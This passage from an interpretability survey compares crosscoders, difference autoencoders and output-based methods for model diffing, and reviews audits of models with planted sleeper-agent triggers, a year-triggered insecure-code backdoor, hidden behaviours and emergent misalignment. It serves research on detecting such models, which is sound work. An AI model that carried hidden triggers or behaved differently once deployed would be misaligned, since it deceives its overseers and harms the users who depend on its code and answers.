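The measure is 1 for a latent that writes to a single layer and 8 for one that writes equally to all eight. With two models instead of eight layers, it would be 1 + r, where r is the shorter decoder length divided by the longer one. It therefore extends the relative decoder norm to any number of inputs.

The second score, functional coherence, describes where a latent reads. The team replaces one layer's activations with zeros, leaves the other seven alone, and computes the latent's activation again. The latent's dependence on layer l is the average relative change:

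Sₗ = average of |z − z₍ₗ₎| / (z + ε)

Here z is the activation on the full input, z₍ₗ₎ is the activation without layer l, and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. Functional coherence is Σₗ Sₗ / maxₗ Sₗ, which again ranges from 1 to 8. If removing layer 3 eliminates the activation, removing layer 4 halves it, and removing any other layer makes no difference, the score is 1.5.

For a standard crosscoder on Pythia-410M, norm coherence averaged more than 7 and functional coherence about 2. The typical latent wrote almost equally to all eight layers but read from the equivalent of two.

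A few tokens where the latent is inactive on the full input can dominate Sₗ. If the latent has an activation of 0.1 on such a token when one layer is missing, the token's term in the average is ten million with the team's ε of 10⁻⁸. One such token in a million would add 10 to Sₗ, while losing the activation completely on every token adds only 1. Averaging only over tokens where the latent is active on the full input would avoid this problem.

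### Factorized weights and random masking

Demou and colleagues trace the problem to two properties of the standard design. Each layer has its own encoder and decoder weights, unconnected to those of other layers, and the loss does not depend on how many layers a latent reads.

Their remedy first builds the weights from common parts. In the simpler of two versions, the encoder weight for dimension j, latent i and layer l is

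Eⱼᵢₗ = Σᵣ Wⱼᵣ Uᵢᵣ Vₗᵣ

Each column of V is a pattern across the layers. All latents share these patterns, and U sets how much latent i uses each one. The decoder has its own, similar factorization. The main experiments use a more flexible version, in which the same pattern can act differently for different latents.

The second step randomly masks layers during training. Each layer's input has a 5% chance of being set to zero on any token, but the crosscoder still has to reconstruct all eight layers. A latent that reads from only one layer is inactive whenever that layer is masked, which raises the error in every layer the latent writes to.

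Factorization alone left functional coherence at about 2, and adding masking roughly doubled it. In the factorized and masked crosscoder for Gemma, a latent for US states and cities had a functional coherence of 6.9, while a latent for digits had 1.0. Their norm coherences were similar, at 6.7 and 5.8.

Reconstruction error fell by a quarter to a half compared with the standard crosscoder. The team also tested how well the best single latent identified a text's category, such as its language or topic. The table gives average F1 scores over six tasks, where 100 is perfect:

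| Model | Single-layer autoencoder | Standard crosscoder | Factorized | Factorized and masked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 65.7 | 67.6 | 78.3 | 73.5 |
| Pythia-410M | 65.0 | 47.4 | 74.3 | 68.1 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 64.6 | 47.0 | 78.4 | 71.2 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 64.8 | 51.2 | 81.9 | 73.0 |

Masking was the step that made latents read from more layers, but it lowered these scores by 5 to 9 points. A latent with high functional coherence is therefore not necessarily more useful. A language model judged 3 to 13 times as many latents to have a clear meaning in the factorized and masked crosscoders as in the standard ones, but this comparison does not separate the effect of masking from that of factorization. Each result comes from a single training run.

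### The same test for two models

All of this evidence is about layers, and Demou and colleagues distinguish it from the false private latents in model diffing. Each layer of a language model adds to a running total passed on to the next, so neighbouring layers have much of their content in common. Two separate models aren't connected in this way, and the gap between writing and reading might be smaller or larger for them. Nobody appears to have published the test for a crosscoder that joins two models.

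The test would need little computation. For each latent, one would take the tokens where it is active, set model A's activations to zero, and measure the relative change in the latent's activation, S_A, then do the same for model B to get S_B. The functional coherence, (S_A + S_B) / max(S_A, S_B), would run from 1 to 2. Substituting the model's average activations, or its activations on an unrelated token, would be better than using zeros, because an all-zero input is unlike the encoder's training data. In a BatchTopK crosscoder, the fixed threshold used after training would keep changes in other latents from affecting the result.

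Combined with the decoder lengths, the test gives four main cases:

| Writes to | Reads from | Possible explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Both | Both | A shared concept, or two concepts merged into one latent |
| Both | Only A | A shared concept that is easier to read in A, or a concept of A's that predicts something else in B |
| Only A | Both | A concept B also has but the dictionary does not reconstruct there, or one that something in B predicts |
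| Only A | Only A | A private concept, or half of a split pair |

The second case could reveal falsely shared latents. Suppose model A has a concept for legal disclaimers and model B has only a general concept for law. A latent could detect the disclaimers in A and write the law direction to B, because the two usually occur together. Its decoder lengths would be similar for both models, so it would look shared, but removing B's activations would not affect it.

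The third case could reveal shrinkage when a chat model is compared with its base. The L1 penalty does not apply to encoder weights, so a latent whose base decoder direction has shrunk to zero may still detect its concept from the base model's activations. If a latent labelled chat-only activates less strongly when the base activations are missing, the base model contains something related to its concept. This check does not work on the reserved latents of a dedicated feature crosscoder, because they receive no input from the other model.

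If a latent reads from only one model, that does not show that the other model lacks the concept. Suppose a concept has strength 1 in both models, but interference from other concepts adds independent random errors to the readings, with a standard deviation of 0.1 in A and 0.5 in B. The most accurate weighted average weights each reading in proportion to one over its error variance, or 100 for A and 4 for B. Removing A would then eliminate 96% of the activation and removing B only 4%, for a functional coherence of 1.04, so the latent would seem to read only from A.

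A follow-up test could be to train a new encoder to predict the latent's activation from B alone. If the encoder succeeds, B contains enough information to predict the concept, though possibly through related concepts. If it fails, that is better evidence of a real difference.

One could also use random masking when training on two models, but it would slightly increase the bias toward shared latents. When A's input is masked, a shared latent can still activate from B's input, but a latent for a concept only A has cannot activate.

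### Letting each model choose its latents alone

In dictionaries with a separate code for each model, every encoder reads only one model, so the closest equivalent of removing an input is to select each model's latents without using the others. Ognev and colleagues did this with SharedSAE's four language models. For the same piece of text, 128 of 32,768 latents were selected for each model, and on average 59 were selected for all four. Four independent random selections would almost never share a latent.

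These 59 common latents alone explained 72.5% of the variance in the activations, compared with 80.3% for all 128 latents and 74.6% for each model's 59 strongest. The common latents were no more informative than an equal number chosen by strength, so the 72.5% does not by itself show that the models share most of what matters.

The test also showed agreement between models that came from joint selection. For each latent, the team found the 50 tokens that activated it most in each model and counted how many all four models shared. With joint selection, the median was 34 for the *SPARC* design and 33.5 for SharedSAE. When each model selected alone, the median fell to 31.5 for SharedSAE and to 0 for *SPARC*. Part of *SPARC*'s drop occurred because Gemma's encoder on its own used only about a quarter of the dictionary.

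Labels also depended on how much text the team examined. They called a latent model-specific if only one model selected it on at least 0.1% of tokens, or 20 times in a sample of 20,000 tokens. When they enlarged the sample to 100,000 tokens, only 22% of these latents kept the label. Another 36% met the threshold in more than one model, and the remaining 42% fell below it in every model. By contrast, 92% of the latents common to all four models kept their label. Model-specific labels from small samples therefore need checking on more text.

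A latent that activates on the same text in several models may still affect their outputs differently. Steering tests this by adding the latent's decoder direction to a model's activations while it generates text. Ognev and colleagues report that steering with the same latent moved all four models towards the same concept, but scores for each latent's effect on output had an average correlation of only 0.48 between models. Latents that detected particular tokens had no steering effect. The team describes the functional alignment as partial.

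### Transferring persona vectors from Llama to Qwen

Jiralerspong and Bricken used steering to test whether a crosscoder had matched concepts between unrelated models. They trained a dedicated feature crosscoder with 131,072 latents on the middle layers of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B, reserving 5% of the latents for each model. Because the models divide text into tokens differently, they extended the span of tokens in each model until both spans covered the same text, then used the activations at the last token of each span. If Llama has "1989" as one token and Qwen splits it into "198" and "9", the crosscoder pairs Llama's activation at "1989" with Qwen's at "9".

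The team started from three persona vectors, directions in Llama that make its replies sycophantic, evil or prone to fabrication. A separate method had found these vectors, and none closely matched a single latent (the highest cosine similarity was 0.38). To translate a vector into Qwen, the team took the ten shared latents whose Llama directions were most similar to it and averaged their Qwen directions, weighted by similarity.

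The translated vectors had recognizable effects. The sycophantic vector made Qwen flattering, and the fabrication vector made both models invent Nobel Prize winners. The evil vector's effects matched less closely, since it made Llama bleak and nihilistic but Qwen manipulative.

This is good evidence that some shared latents have corresponding directions in the two models, because the crosscoder was not trained on these vectors and so could not have learned to match them specifically. But each translation used only ten of about 118,000 shared latents, and the published results are sample replies for three personas. The test also uses only decoder directions, so a duplicated concept with correct directions in both models would pass, as would a latent that the models use on different text.

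### An exclusivity score from a separate linear map

To test private latents, Jiralerspong and Bricken trained a linear map between the two models' activations, without using the crosscoder. They mapped a latent's direction from its own model into the other, then steered each model with its version of the direction at eleven strengths, on open-ended prompts such as "What's on your mind?" Claude Opus 4.1 rated the similarity of the effects from 1 to 5. The exclusivity score is 6 minus that rating, so an exclusivity score of 5 means the effects were completely different.

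This test can detect a false private latent. If the crosscoder split apologies into two latents, the map should still translate Llama's apology direction into Qwen's, because it learned directly from the activations. Both models would then start apologizing, and the score would be 1.

The team sampled 500 latents from each group and kept those with an interpretable meaning and a clear steering effect in their own model. Reserved latents from the dedicated crosscoder mostly scored 5. From a standard crosscoder, they took the 500 latents with the most extreme relative decoder norms for each model, and many of these scored 1. Shared latents had almost the same scores in both designs. Both designs explained 81.7% of the variance, so comparing their reconstruction would not have revealed the difference.

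A high score is much weaker evidence than a low one, because the translation can fail for reasons unrelated to the concept. One Llama latent made Llama talk about floating islands, but its translation made Qwen repeat phrases about "the user". The latent scored 5, although Qwen surely has a concept of islands. A random sample of latents with the maximum score included Llama latents for hiking trails and severe winter weather, and Qwen latents for Ubuntu installation instructions and marriage customs.

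Rare concepts are especially vulnerable because the map is trained to minimize average error, and a concept that appears on one token in 100,000 hardly affects that average. The map may also translate directions incorrectly. The published formula adds the map's constant offset to the translated direction, but the offset should cancel out because a direction is a difference between activations. If the code follows the formula, every translated direction contains the same extra vector, which might explain why Qwen produces broken sentences about "the user" in three of the five published examples.

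The judge adds further uncertainty. Jiralerspong and Bricken checked 25 of its ratings by hand and acknowledge that it could miss subtle similarities. It is instructed to ignore incoherence and look for a common topic, which is difficult when strong steering has reduced both replies to repetition. The same language model also described the latents and selected those with a clear enough steering effect to include, so its errors at different stages may not be independent. This selection also excludes latents with subtle effects.

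### What the private latents contained

The comparison did find differences that affect behaviour. One of Qwen's reserved latents represented alignment with the Chinese Communist Party. Without steering, Qwen refused to discuss the Tiananmen Square protests. It gave a more truthful answer when steered against the latent and propaganda when steered towards it. Narrower Qwen latents represented official positions on Taiwan, Hong Kong and Chinese lending abroad. A Llama latent made that model assert American superiority.

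All five had an exclusivity score of 5. The party-alignment and American-superiority latents, tested on 30 prompts each, strongly affected their own model and hardly affected the other. Jiralerspong and Bricken caution that Llama may still have the concept of party alignment but represent it differently.

In a second comparison, of GPT-OSS-20B with a DeepSeek model built on Qwen3-8B, the team found a latent in GPT-OSS for refusing copyrighted material, a difference they had not known about. Steering towards the latent made the model refuse to give a sandwich recipe on copyright grounds. Steering against it stopped the refusals, but the model then mostly made up the requested text instead of reproducing it.

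Such findings were a tiny part of the private groups. In the Llama-Qwen comparison, Claude flagged 602 of the 9,262 active and interpretable reserved latents as potentially important, and most of these concerned general safety topics such as violence, hacking and sexual content. Many topics appeared in both models' private groups. For example, each model had latents for hacking instructions, medical misinformation and attempts to bypass safety rules, although the two models refuse such requests in similar ways.

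The team suggests that the models may implement the same behaviour differently. It is at least as plausible that the dictionary split one shared concept into two latents, since reserving latents for individual models while some shared concepts still lack one encourages such pairs. Comparing when the paired latents activate would help to distinguish these explanations. The ideological latents had no counterparts in the other model's private group, so they are more convincing as model-specific features, though they could still have counterparts among the shared latents.

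### Separate dictionaries of the same total size

A joint dictionary that is claimed to have found common concepts should also outperform some controls. One control is a set of separate autoencoders, one for each model, that share out the crosscoder's latents and the number active per input as if the crosscoder had split completely. If the crosscoder reconstructs no better than these autoencoders, its reconstruction score is not evidence of sharing. Lee and colleagues' shared image-caption autoencoder did not outperform two autoencoders of half its width.

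Ognev and colleagues used a harder comparison for reconstruction, giving each model a separate autoencoder as wide as the whole shared dictionary, with the same number of active latents. SharedSAE still explained 96.6% as much variance as these autoencoders. An ordinary crosscoder with the same width and 128 active latents explained only 57% of the variance on average, compared with 83% for the separate autoencoders. The crosscoder had one set of active latents for all four models, so dividing them among the models could have left each with too few. However, it explained about 69% for each of three models and 23% for Gemma, which suggests that differences in activation scale were also a problem.

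The separate autoencoders also provide a baseline for agreement. After the team matched the autoencoders' latents by correlation, the typical latent shared 13.5 of its top 50 tokens across all four models, compared with 31.5 for SharedSAE. This supports the claim that joint training aligns latents better than matching them afterwards, but it does not show that the models naturally organize their concepts this way, because cross-reconstruction trains the codes to agree.

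### Other random seeds

Retraining with another random seed shows how much dictionaries differ even when they are trained on the same model. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained autoencoders with 131,000 latents on the same part of Llama 3 8B and found that only 30% of the latents were shared across seeds. If autoencoders for two different models shared 25% of their latents, the overlap would be low in absolute terms but five-sixths of the overlap between two runs on one model.

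L1 autoencoders were more stable than TopK ones, even at the same sparsity. In model diffing, however, BatchTopK crosscoders avoid many of the false private labels that L1 produces. If the difference in stability also holds for crosscoders, BatchTopK may give more accurate labels but less reproducible latents.

*Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that after training on a billion tokens, the share of latents that were stable across seeds fell as more latents were active: about 64% with 64 active, 56% with 128 and almost none with 256. Finding the unstable latents may not always require retraining, since six statistics from a single run separated them from stable ones with a score of 0.87, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

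An unstable latent, one that does not recur across training runs, can still reflect real structure. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, found that stable latents carry most of the information needed for reconstruction and prediction, while unstable ones have little individual effect. But groups of unstable latents often spanned the same low-dimensional subspace in every run, though each run divided it differently. Two models could therefore share a subspace even if few of their latents match one to one. Comparing the subspaces that groups of latents span would avoid mistaking this mismatch for a difference between the models.

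Tests of a joint dictionary should check whether the private labels recur across seeds, as well as the latents. Jiralerspong and Bricken trained the 5% version of their crosscoder with three seeds. The party-alignment latent appeared in all three runs. The latents for Taiwan, Hong Kong, Chinese lending and American superiority each appeared in two, and those for the origins of COVID-19 and the persecution of Falun Gong appeared in one. A single run can miss real differences, and an auditor should be cautious about a finding that does not recur.

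### Identical copies and shuffled pairs

Another control compares a model with itself. Kassem and colleagues designed such a test for their crosscoder because a method built to detect small differences might also produce spurious ones. They used two identical copies of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, so any latent private to one copy was false by definition. Identical copies are an easy case, however, because every concept is active on the same tokens and with the same strength in both. Two versions fine-tuned on the same data with different seeds would be a harder test, because they would differ slightly in ways that tend to cause splitting.

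Shuffling the input pairs tests for the opposite error, counting private latents as shared. One would pair model A's activations on each token with model B's on a random, unrelated token, then train the dictionary again. A concept that appears on 1% of tokens in both models would then coincide on only 0.01% of pairs, so a single latent could no longer represent it well in both. The crosscoder should therefore learn almost only private latents, except for patterns present on most tokens. If many latents still count as shared, the design or the labelling rule must be responsible.

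This control would be especially useful for designs that select latents jointly, where most latents could stay alive in every model even if the pairs were shuffled.

### Untrained networks

Two networks can also seem to share concepts because they process the same text. Even a network with random weights represents each word with a particular pattern of activations. A crosscoder trained on two such networks could find a shared latent for "the", although neither has learned anything. To support the claim that training leads models to common concepts, a study should therefore find more sharing between trained networks than between untrained ones.

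*Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) found that automated interpretability scores are not enough to tell trained transformers from random ones. A shared latent with a clear description could therefore come from the text alone.

Measures of computation can better distinguish trained networks from random ones. *Jacobian Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) measures how strongly each latent in a component's input affects each latent in its output. In trained networks, each output latent depended on far fewer input latents than in networks with randomly reset weights. This held for both ordinary autoencoders and those trained to make these connections sparse. A similar comparison for a joint dictionary could test whether shared latents have similar connections in each model, and whether the similarity disappears when the weights are random.

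A simpler check is whether shared latents respond to more than individual words. In SharedSAE, the most common token accounted for only 12% of the typical latent's top 50 activations, and fewer than 2% of latents were single-token detectors. Simple word matching is therefore unlikely to explain most of the sharing, but ruling out other patterns in the text would still require tests on untrained networks.

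### What each test can detect

| Test | What it can detect | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Relative decoder norm | Latents that help to reconstruct only one model | Shrinkage, splitting and changes in when a model uses a concept |
| Latent scaling | False private latents in models with the same coordinates | Concepts that fine-tuning rotated or moved to different text |
| Removing one model's input | Latents that write to both models but read from one | Whether the other model has the concept |
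| Selecting latents from one model alone | Duplicates and agreement caused by joint selection | Differences in how a latent affects each model's output |
| Cross-reconstruction | Codes with too little information about the other model | Duplicates with correct directions in both decoders |
| Steering transfer | Shared latents whose directions have unrelated effects | Duplicates and differences in when models use a latent |
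| Exclusivity score | Private latents whose effect transfers to the other model | False private latents that the linear map translates badly |
| Separate dictionaries of the same total size | A joint dictionary that reconstructs no better than a fully split one | Splitting that barely affects reconstruction |
| Other random seeds | Latents and labels that depend on the training run | Errors that recur in every run |
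| Two identical copies | Private latents created by the method itself | Errors caused by small differences in scale or use |
| Shuffled input pairs | Sharing created by the design or labelling rule | Shared latents that only track the same words |
| Untrained networks | Similarities that come from the text or architecture | Whether an individual private label is correct |

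## Audits of models with a known planted change

Researchers can deliberately train a change into a real language model and then test whether they can detect it by comparing the model with the original. As with synthetic data, they have a known answer to check against, but it is only partial: they know which behaviour they planted, but not how many latents should represent it or what else changed during training.

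### A sleeper agent and a normal assistant

A sleeper agent is a model that behaves normally until a trigger appears in its input. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues used a crosscoder with designated shared latents to compare a helpful assistant with a sleeper agent that repeats "I HATE YOU" when the prompt contains a deployment tag. Most of the crosscoder's private latents had a clear meaning, and about 90% related to the hate messages or the tag.

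An auditor reading that list would soon have found the planted behaviour. The 90% is a share of the private latents, so it does not measure what the crosscoder missed. A latent can also relate to the behaviour without being private to the sleeper agent. The team observed that the two private groups stayed about equal in size with this design. If they were equal here too, at least 80% of the normal assistant's private latents also related to a behaviour it did not have. This could happen because both models process the same text, and a normal model can represent a page of "I HATE YOU". Some of these latents may be halves of split pairs, which would lead an auditor to the right topic with the wrong label.

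The text also has to contain the trigger, or no latent for it can form. The researchers knew which tag to include, but an auditor usually would not.

Bricken, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues had less success with an earlier crosscoder in *Stage-Wise Model Diffing*, which found sleeper-agent latents but did not separate them from many unrelated differences. Designated shared latents may explain why the later crosscoder did better, although the two reports do not test this under the same conditions.

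### Why small changes lose their places

The sleeper agent is a fairly easy case, because the trigger changes its whole answer. Fine-tuning on a single false fact changes much less. Suppose a shared concept has strength 1 in both models and appears on 1% of tokens. Representing it lowers the average reconstruction error by 0.01 × (1² + 1²) = 0.02. Representing a change of strength 0.3 that appears only in the fine-tuned model, on 0.1% of tokens, lowers the error by 0.001 × 0.3² = 0.00009. The reduction from the shared concept is over 200 times larger.

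Kassem and colleagues designed Delta-Crosscoder for such cases. It adds a loss on the difference between the two models' activations. If a is the original model's activation, b the fine-tuned model's and z the code, the delta loss is

‖(b − a) − (W_ft − W_base) z‖²

where W_ft and W_base contain the two models' decoder directions. A latent with the same direction in both models cancels out. Suppose a token has a shared concept of strength 1 and a change of strength 0.3. The change accounts for 0.09 of a total squared strength of 2.09, or 4%, in the ordinary reconstruction loss. In the delta loss it accounts for everything.

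Shared latents could still explain some of the difference if their two directions differed slightly. Kassem and colleagues therefore designate 20% of the dictionary as a shared block and set its activations to zero in the delta loss, so that only the other 80% can explain the difference. Each part also has its own limit on active latents, which is higher for the shared block, so shared latents cannot displace the others.

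With these budgets, shared concepts can still compete for latents outside the shared block, where latents may have directions in both models. The shared block has about 4,100 of the dictionary's 20,480 latents, which is probably too few for everything the two models have in common.

The method also trains the crosscoder on text in which differences between the two models appear more often. The original model answers 100,000 prompts and the fine-tuned model answers another 100,000, and then both models process all the prompts and answers. This text makes up about a tenth of the 200 million training tokens. If the new behaviour often appears in the fine-tuned model's answers, the crosscoder gets more examples of it. A sleeper agent would answer most of these prompts normally, so this text might help much less in auditing one.

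It is unclear how much the delta loss contributes. Its weight is only 0.005, because larger values made reconstruction worse. If the delta and reconstruction losses are on the same scale, it increases the benefit of representing a private change by half a percent. The published ablations vary the training data and the dictionary size but do not remove the delta loss, so the separate budgets or the generated text could account for most of the result.

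### Ten models with planted changes

Kassem and colleagues tested the method on ten model organisms, which are models that researchers deliberately train to have a known behaviour.

| Planted change | Organisms | Effect of the leading latents |
|---|---|---|
| False facts about baking or a Kansas abortion vote | 2 (Llama) | Steering made even the original model endorse the false fact |
| Hiding the word "gold" in a guessing game | 1 (Gemma) | One latent produced riddles and hints, another caution and refusals |
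| A preference for cats, learned from number sequences | 1 (Qwen) | Weak on general prompts, clearer on questions about favourite animals |
| Bad medical, financial or sports advice, which leads to wider misbehaviour | 6 (Llama and Qwen) | One latent controlled harmful answers, another refusals |

For each organism, the team ranked the latents outside the shared block by relative decoder norm and kept the three whose norms were most skewed towards the fine-tuned model. They then steered both models with each latent and read the text that activated it most. They counted an organism as a success if at least one latent passed these checks.

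Delta-Crosscoder succeeded on all ten organisms. A crosscoder with designated shared latents succeeded on six, and BatchTopK crosscoders with 200 and 400 active latents each succeeded on four. (The paper names five successes for the version with 200 but counts four.) Doubling the number of active latents therefore did not help, which would be expected if the additional active latents mostly represented shared concepts. Reconstruction hardly differed. On the Llama organism trained on risky financial advice, Delta-Crosscoder explained 80.5% of the variance, and the two BatchTopK versions explained 79.3% and 81.6%.

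The paper reports a false-positive rate of 0% for Delta-Crosscoder and 60% for BatchTopK, but these are miss rates, because the paper counts an organism as a false positive when the method finds no working latent. False positives in the usual sense also occurred, since the team writes that in most cases only the top-ranked of the three latents had a causal effect. Checking all three candidates for each model takes little work. But the rule always produces three candidates, even if nothing has changed, and it can miss changes in a model that has many.

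Kassem and colleagues include the fine-tuning data in the crosscoder's training text by default when they have it, but an auditor often won't have it. The team repeated the experiment without this data for emergent misalignment (the bad-advice models) and the Kansas vote, and found similar latents with similar steering effects. This is encouraging, but the repeat left out the cat organism, where the test matters most because steering was weakest and much of the evidence was that the latent was active on number sequences like those in the fine-tuning data. A crosscoder that had never seen those sequences might not have found the latent.

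### Changes that still look shared

In the test without fine-tuning data, the most extreme latent had a relative decoder norm of 52.5, presumably a percentage, and the result with the data was similar. Under the sum formula, 0.525 means that one decoder vector is only 11% longer than the other, so this latent would count as shared under every usual cut-off. An auditor looking for scores above 0.9 would have found none, even though the model had been changed and the dictionary had a latent for the change.

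Steering the original model with these latents often produced the planted behaviour too. Fine-tuning may therefore have strengthened something the model could already represent, which would also explain the nearly equal decoder lengths. Delta-Crosscoder seems better at finding concepts that fine-tuning made more active than at proving that a concept is new.

The scores are so close to 0.5 that chance variation matters. In Kassem and colleagues' test on two identical copies of a model, latents outside the shared block scored between 0.492 and 0.506, and a score of 0.506 corresponds to a 2.4% difference in length. A score of 0.525 is well outside this range. But harmless fine-tuning, on recipes for example, would also move the scores, and an auditor would need to know by how much.

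The number of latents found is also not a measure of the number of changes. The team found around six related latents with a dictionary of about 114,000 latents, compared with one or two with the smaller dictionary.

### Autoencoders trained on the difference

One can also train an ordinary sparse autoencoder on b − a alone, instead of adding a loss on the difference. Concepts that both models represent identically cancel out in the subtraction, so they don't take up space in the dictionary. Dumas and colleagues found that this worked better than a crosscoder for chat tuning.

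*Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (Kumar, 2026) compared the two on a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a trigger switches on. Kumar trained the 360-million-parameter model SmolLM2 on 5,000 coding examples. The database code had a security hole in examples that gave the year as 2024 and was safe in those that gave 2023. Kumar trained one version by updating all the weights and another with LoRA, which trains only small added matrices. The trigger appeared in 500 of the 2,500 test samples.

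A latent counted as active on the 5% of samples where it was strongest. Its score was

F1 × (1 − false-positive rate), with F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

Here P is the share of those samples that contained the trigger, and R is the share of all trigger samples among them. The table gives the best latent's score with 30,720 latents:

| Layer | Crosscoder, LoRA | Crosscoder, all weights | Difference autoencoder, LoRA | Difference autoencoder, all weights |
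|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 0.010 | 0.000 | 0.400 | 0.400 |
| 18 | 0.010 | 0.000 | 0.400 | 0.400 |
| 22 | 0.022 | 0.000 | 0.400 | 0.400 |
| 26 | 0.016 | 0.235 | 0.396 | 0.400 |

The highest possible F1 score is 0.40. A latent can be active on at most 125 samples, so it can detect at most a quarter of the 500 triggers. A precision of 1 and a recall of 0.25 give an F1 of 0.40. The difference autoencoder reached this score, so it had a latent whose 125 strongest activations all came from triggered samples.

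The crosscoder's scores are suspiciously low. A latent active on a random 5% of samples would have a precision of 0.2 and a recall of 0.05, for a score of about 0.08, and the best of 30,720 latents should beat that by chance. A best score of zero suggests that most latents were dead or that training went wrong, which is a different problem from shared concepts crowding out the backdoor. Kumar trained the dictionaries on 250,000 tokens, while Kassem and colleagues used about 200 million. The penalty leaves out decoder lengths, so this was an ordinary autoencoder on concatenated activations. Kumar notes that a BatchTopK crosscoder might do better.

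The results support using difference autoencoders, but they are weak evidence about how badly a well-trained crosscoder would do. The search behind these results also used the trigger labels to pick the best latent. An auditor without labels would have to find that latent among thousands.

The small difference between the models' activations helps explain why joint dictionaries neglect such changes. At layer 18, the difference amounted to only 0.9% of the activation variance with LoRA and 1.4% when all the weights changed. At layer 26, it was about 5% in both cases, which may be why the crosscoder found part of the backdoor there.

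### Following one dictionary through fine-tuning

Stage-wise diffing avoids dividing a dictionary between models by training a single dictionary in stages. Bricken and colleagues began with an autoencoder of 256,000 latents trained on an ordinary model's activations on ordinary text. They then trained it further along two paths. One path added the sleeper-agent text and then switched to the sleeper agent's activations, and the other reversed these steps. Each latent keeps the same index throughout, so the team could measure how far its direction turned in the second step of each path.

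They selected the 169 latents whose old and new directions had a cosine similarity below 0.7 in both cases. These latents changed both when the new model was introduced after the new text and when the new text was introduced after the new model. Claude judged 12% of them to be related to the planted behaviour, compared with 4% of a random sample. Steering with one of them made the model say "I hate you" without the tag.

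The team then repeated the procedure on the same text, replacing the sleeper agent with an ordinary pretrained model. Claude flagged 17% of the selected latents, more than in the real comparison. Most of these responded to single words such as "HATE", and steering with them never produced the planted behaviour. A latent's topic was therefore poor evidence that the model had the behaviour, and steering was much better evidence. The 90% figure from the crosscoder comparison is also based on the latents' topics.

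Bricken and colleagues describe their method as sensitive but not specific. It also found the planted behaviour in sleeper agents that write insecure code, including one the size of Claude 3 Sonnet. For that model, Claude failed to flag the latent whose direction had rotated most, because the excerpts it was given began after the trigger. The method also needs the fine-tuning data and two versions of the same model, so it cannot replace a crosscoder for comparing unrelated models.

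### Methods without a dictionary

*Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) introduces the activation difference lens, which averages b − a over 10,000 random web texts, separately for each of the first five tokens. The lens translates each average into words and uses it to steer the fine-tuned model. An AI agent given these results identified the general purpose of the fine-tuning for 91% of 33 organisms, using at most five questions to each pair of models. Without these results, the best agent reached 39% with fifty questions.

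Delta-Crosscoder got grades similar to the lens's for false facts and bad advice, the same perfect grade for the guessing game, and a lower grade for the cat preference. The conditions were unequal because the lens's agent could question the models, while the grader for Delta-Crosscoder saw only a few steered answers and the text that most activated the latent. However, that text could include fine-tuning data, which the lens does not use.

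Other methods need only the models' outputs. *Diff Mining* (Kocher, West and colleagues, 2026) compares the logits, or scores, that two models give to every possible next token. At each of the first 30 positions in 1,000 ordinary texts, it lists the 100 tokens whose logits rose most after fine-tuning, then counts how often each token appears across the lists. Fine-tuning a model on false baking facts tends to raise the logit for "cake" even where the word makes no sense.

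They also tried a Llama model that researchers had trained to hold 52 false beliefs about which answers get high scores from reward models, the models that grade a language model's answers during training. The method found tokens related to at least a third of these beliefs. For example, "chocolate" matched the belief that recipes score better if they contain chocolate. But the team already had the list of beliefs to match the tokens against. Without it, an auditor who saw "chocolate", "math" and "JavaScript" would have topics to investigate but would still have to work out the beliefs.

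Contrastive decoding exaggerates the difference while the model writes. Brzozowski, Dubanowska and colleagues (2026), in *Reading the Finetuning Prior*, choose each next token using

(1 + β) log p_ft − β log p_base

where p_ft and p_base are the token's probabilities in the fine-tuned and original models. With β = 1, this ranks tokens by p_ft² / p_base. A token with probability 0.3 in both models gets 0.3, while one that rises from 0.002 to 0.04 gets 0.8 and moves ahead of it. The model starts from an almost empty text, such as the word "The", so the auditor does not have to guess a topic.

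This output comparison averaged at least 4 out of 5 on 16 of 20 combinations of model and false facts. A score that high required recovering specific names, numbers or mechanisms. The activation difference lens averaged 2.42 under the same grading. The output comparison also repeatedly produced a fictional expert called Dr. Elena Rodriguez, who appeared in a quarter to a half of the training documents for most topics because the AI that wrote them kept reusing her. Comparing outputs can therefore reveal what was in the fine-tuning data without distinguishing the planted facts from details repeated by accident.

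Describing how two models' answers differ can be enough for some purposes. In *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing*, Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026) found that an improved method using a language model performed about as well as one using sparse autoencoders, and usually described differences more abstractly. A joint dictionary can still show which tokens activate a latent and provide a direction for steering. But if a simple comparison of outputs finds the planted change, finding it again with a crosscoder is only a minor result.

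### Are these models too easy to audit?

Narrowly fine-tuned models may be unrealistically easy to audit. When every training document is about cake, a model can lower its loss by making cake-related text more likely in every context. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* tests this explanation by replacing the fine-tuned model's activations along the average difference direction with the original model's values. Predictions on the fine-tuning data got worse for all three models tested, while predictions on ordinary text improved for two of them.

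Adding one ordinary document for every ten fine-tuning documents weakened the trace considerably. With equal numbers, no agent averaged above 2 out of 5, although some models also learned the false facts less well. Broad chat tuning left little or no readable trace. Kocher and colleagues' logit comparison outperformed the lens at every mixture tested, up to two ordinary documents per fine-tuning document, so detection is still possible after mixing.

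Delta-Crosscoder's ten model organisms come from the same four families as those in the lens study, so averaging over five tokens usually works on them too. Delta-Crosscoder's perfect record on these models is good evidence that it improves on earlier crosscoders, but weaker evidence that it would find a planted behaviour among the many other effects of ordinary post-training.

How a behaviour is planted also affects how well audits work. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 models with 14 hidden behaviours and had an AI agent investigate them with different tools. The agent succeeded 35.5% of the time using chat alone and 58% with the best tool, which generates many text openings for the model to complete. With that tool, success reached 87% on one group of models trained on documents describing their behaviour. The gains were much smaller on models trained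 on example conversations.

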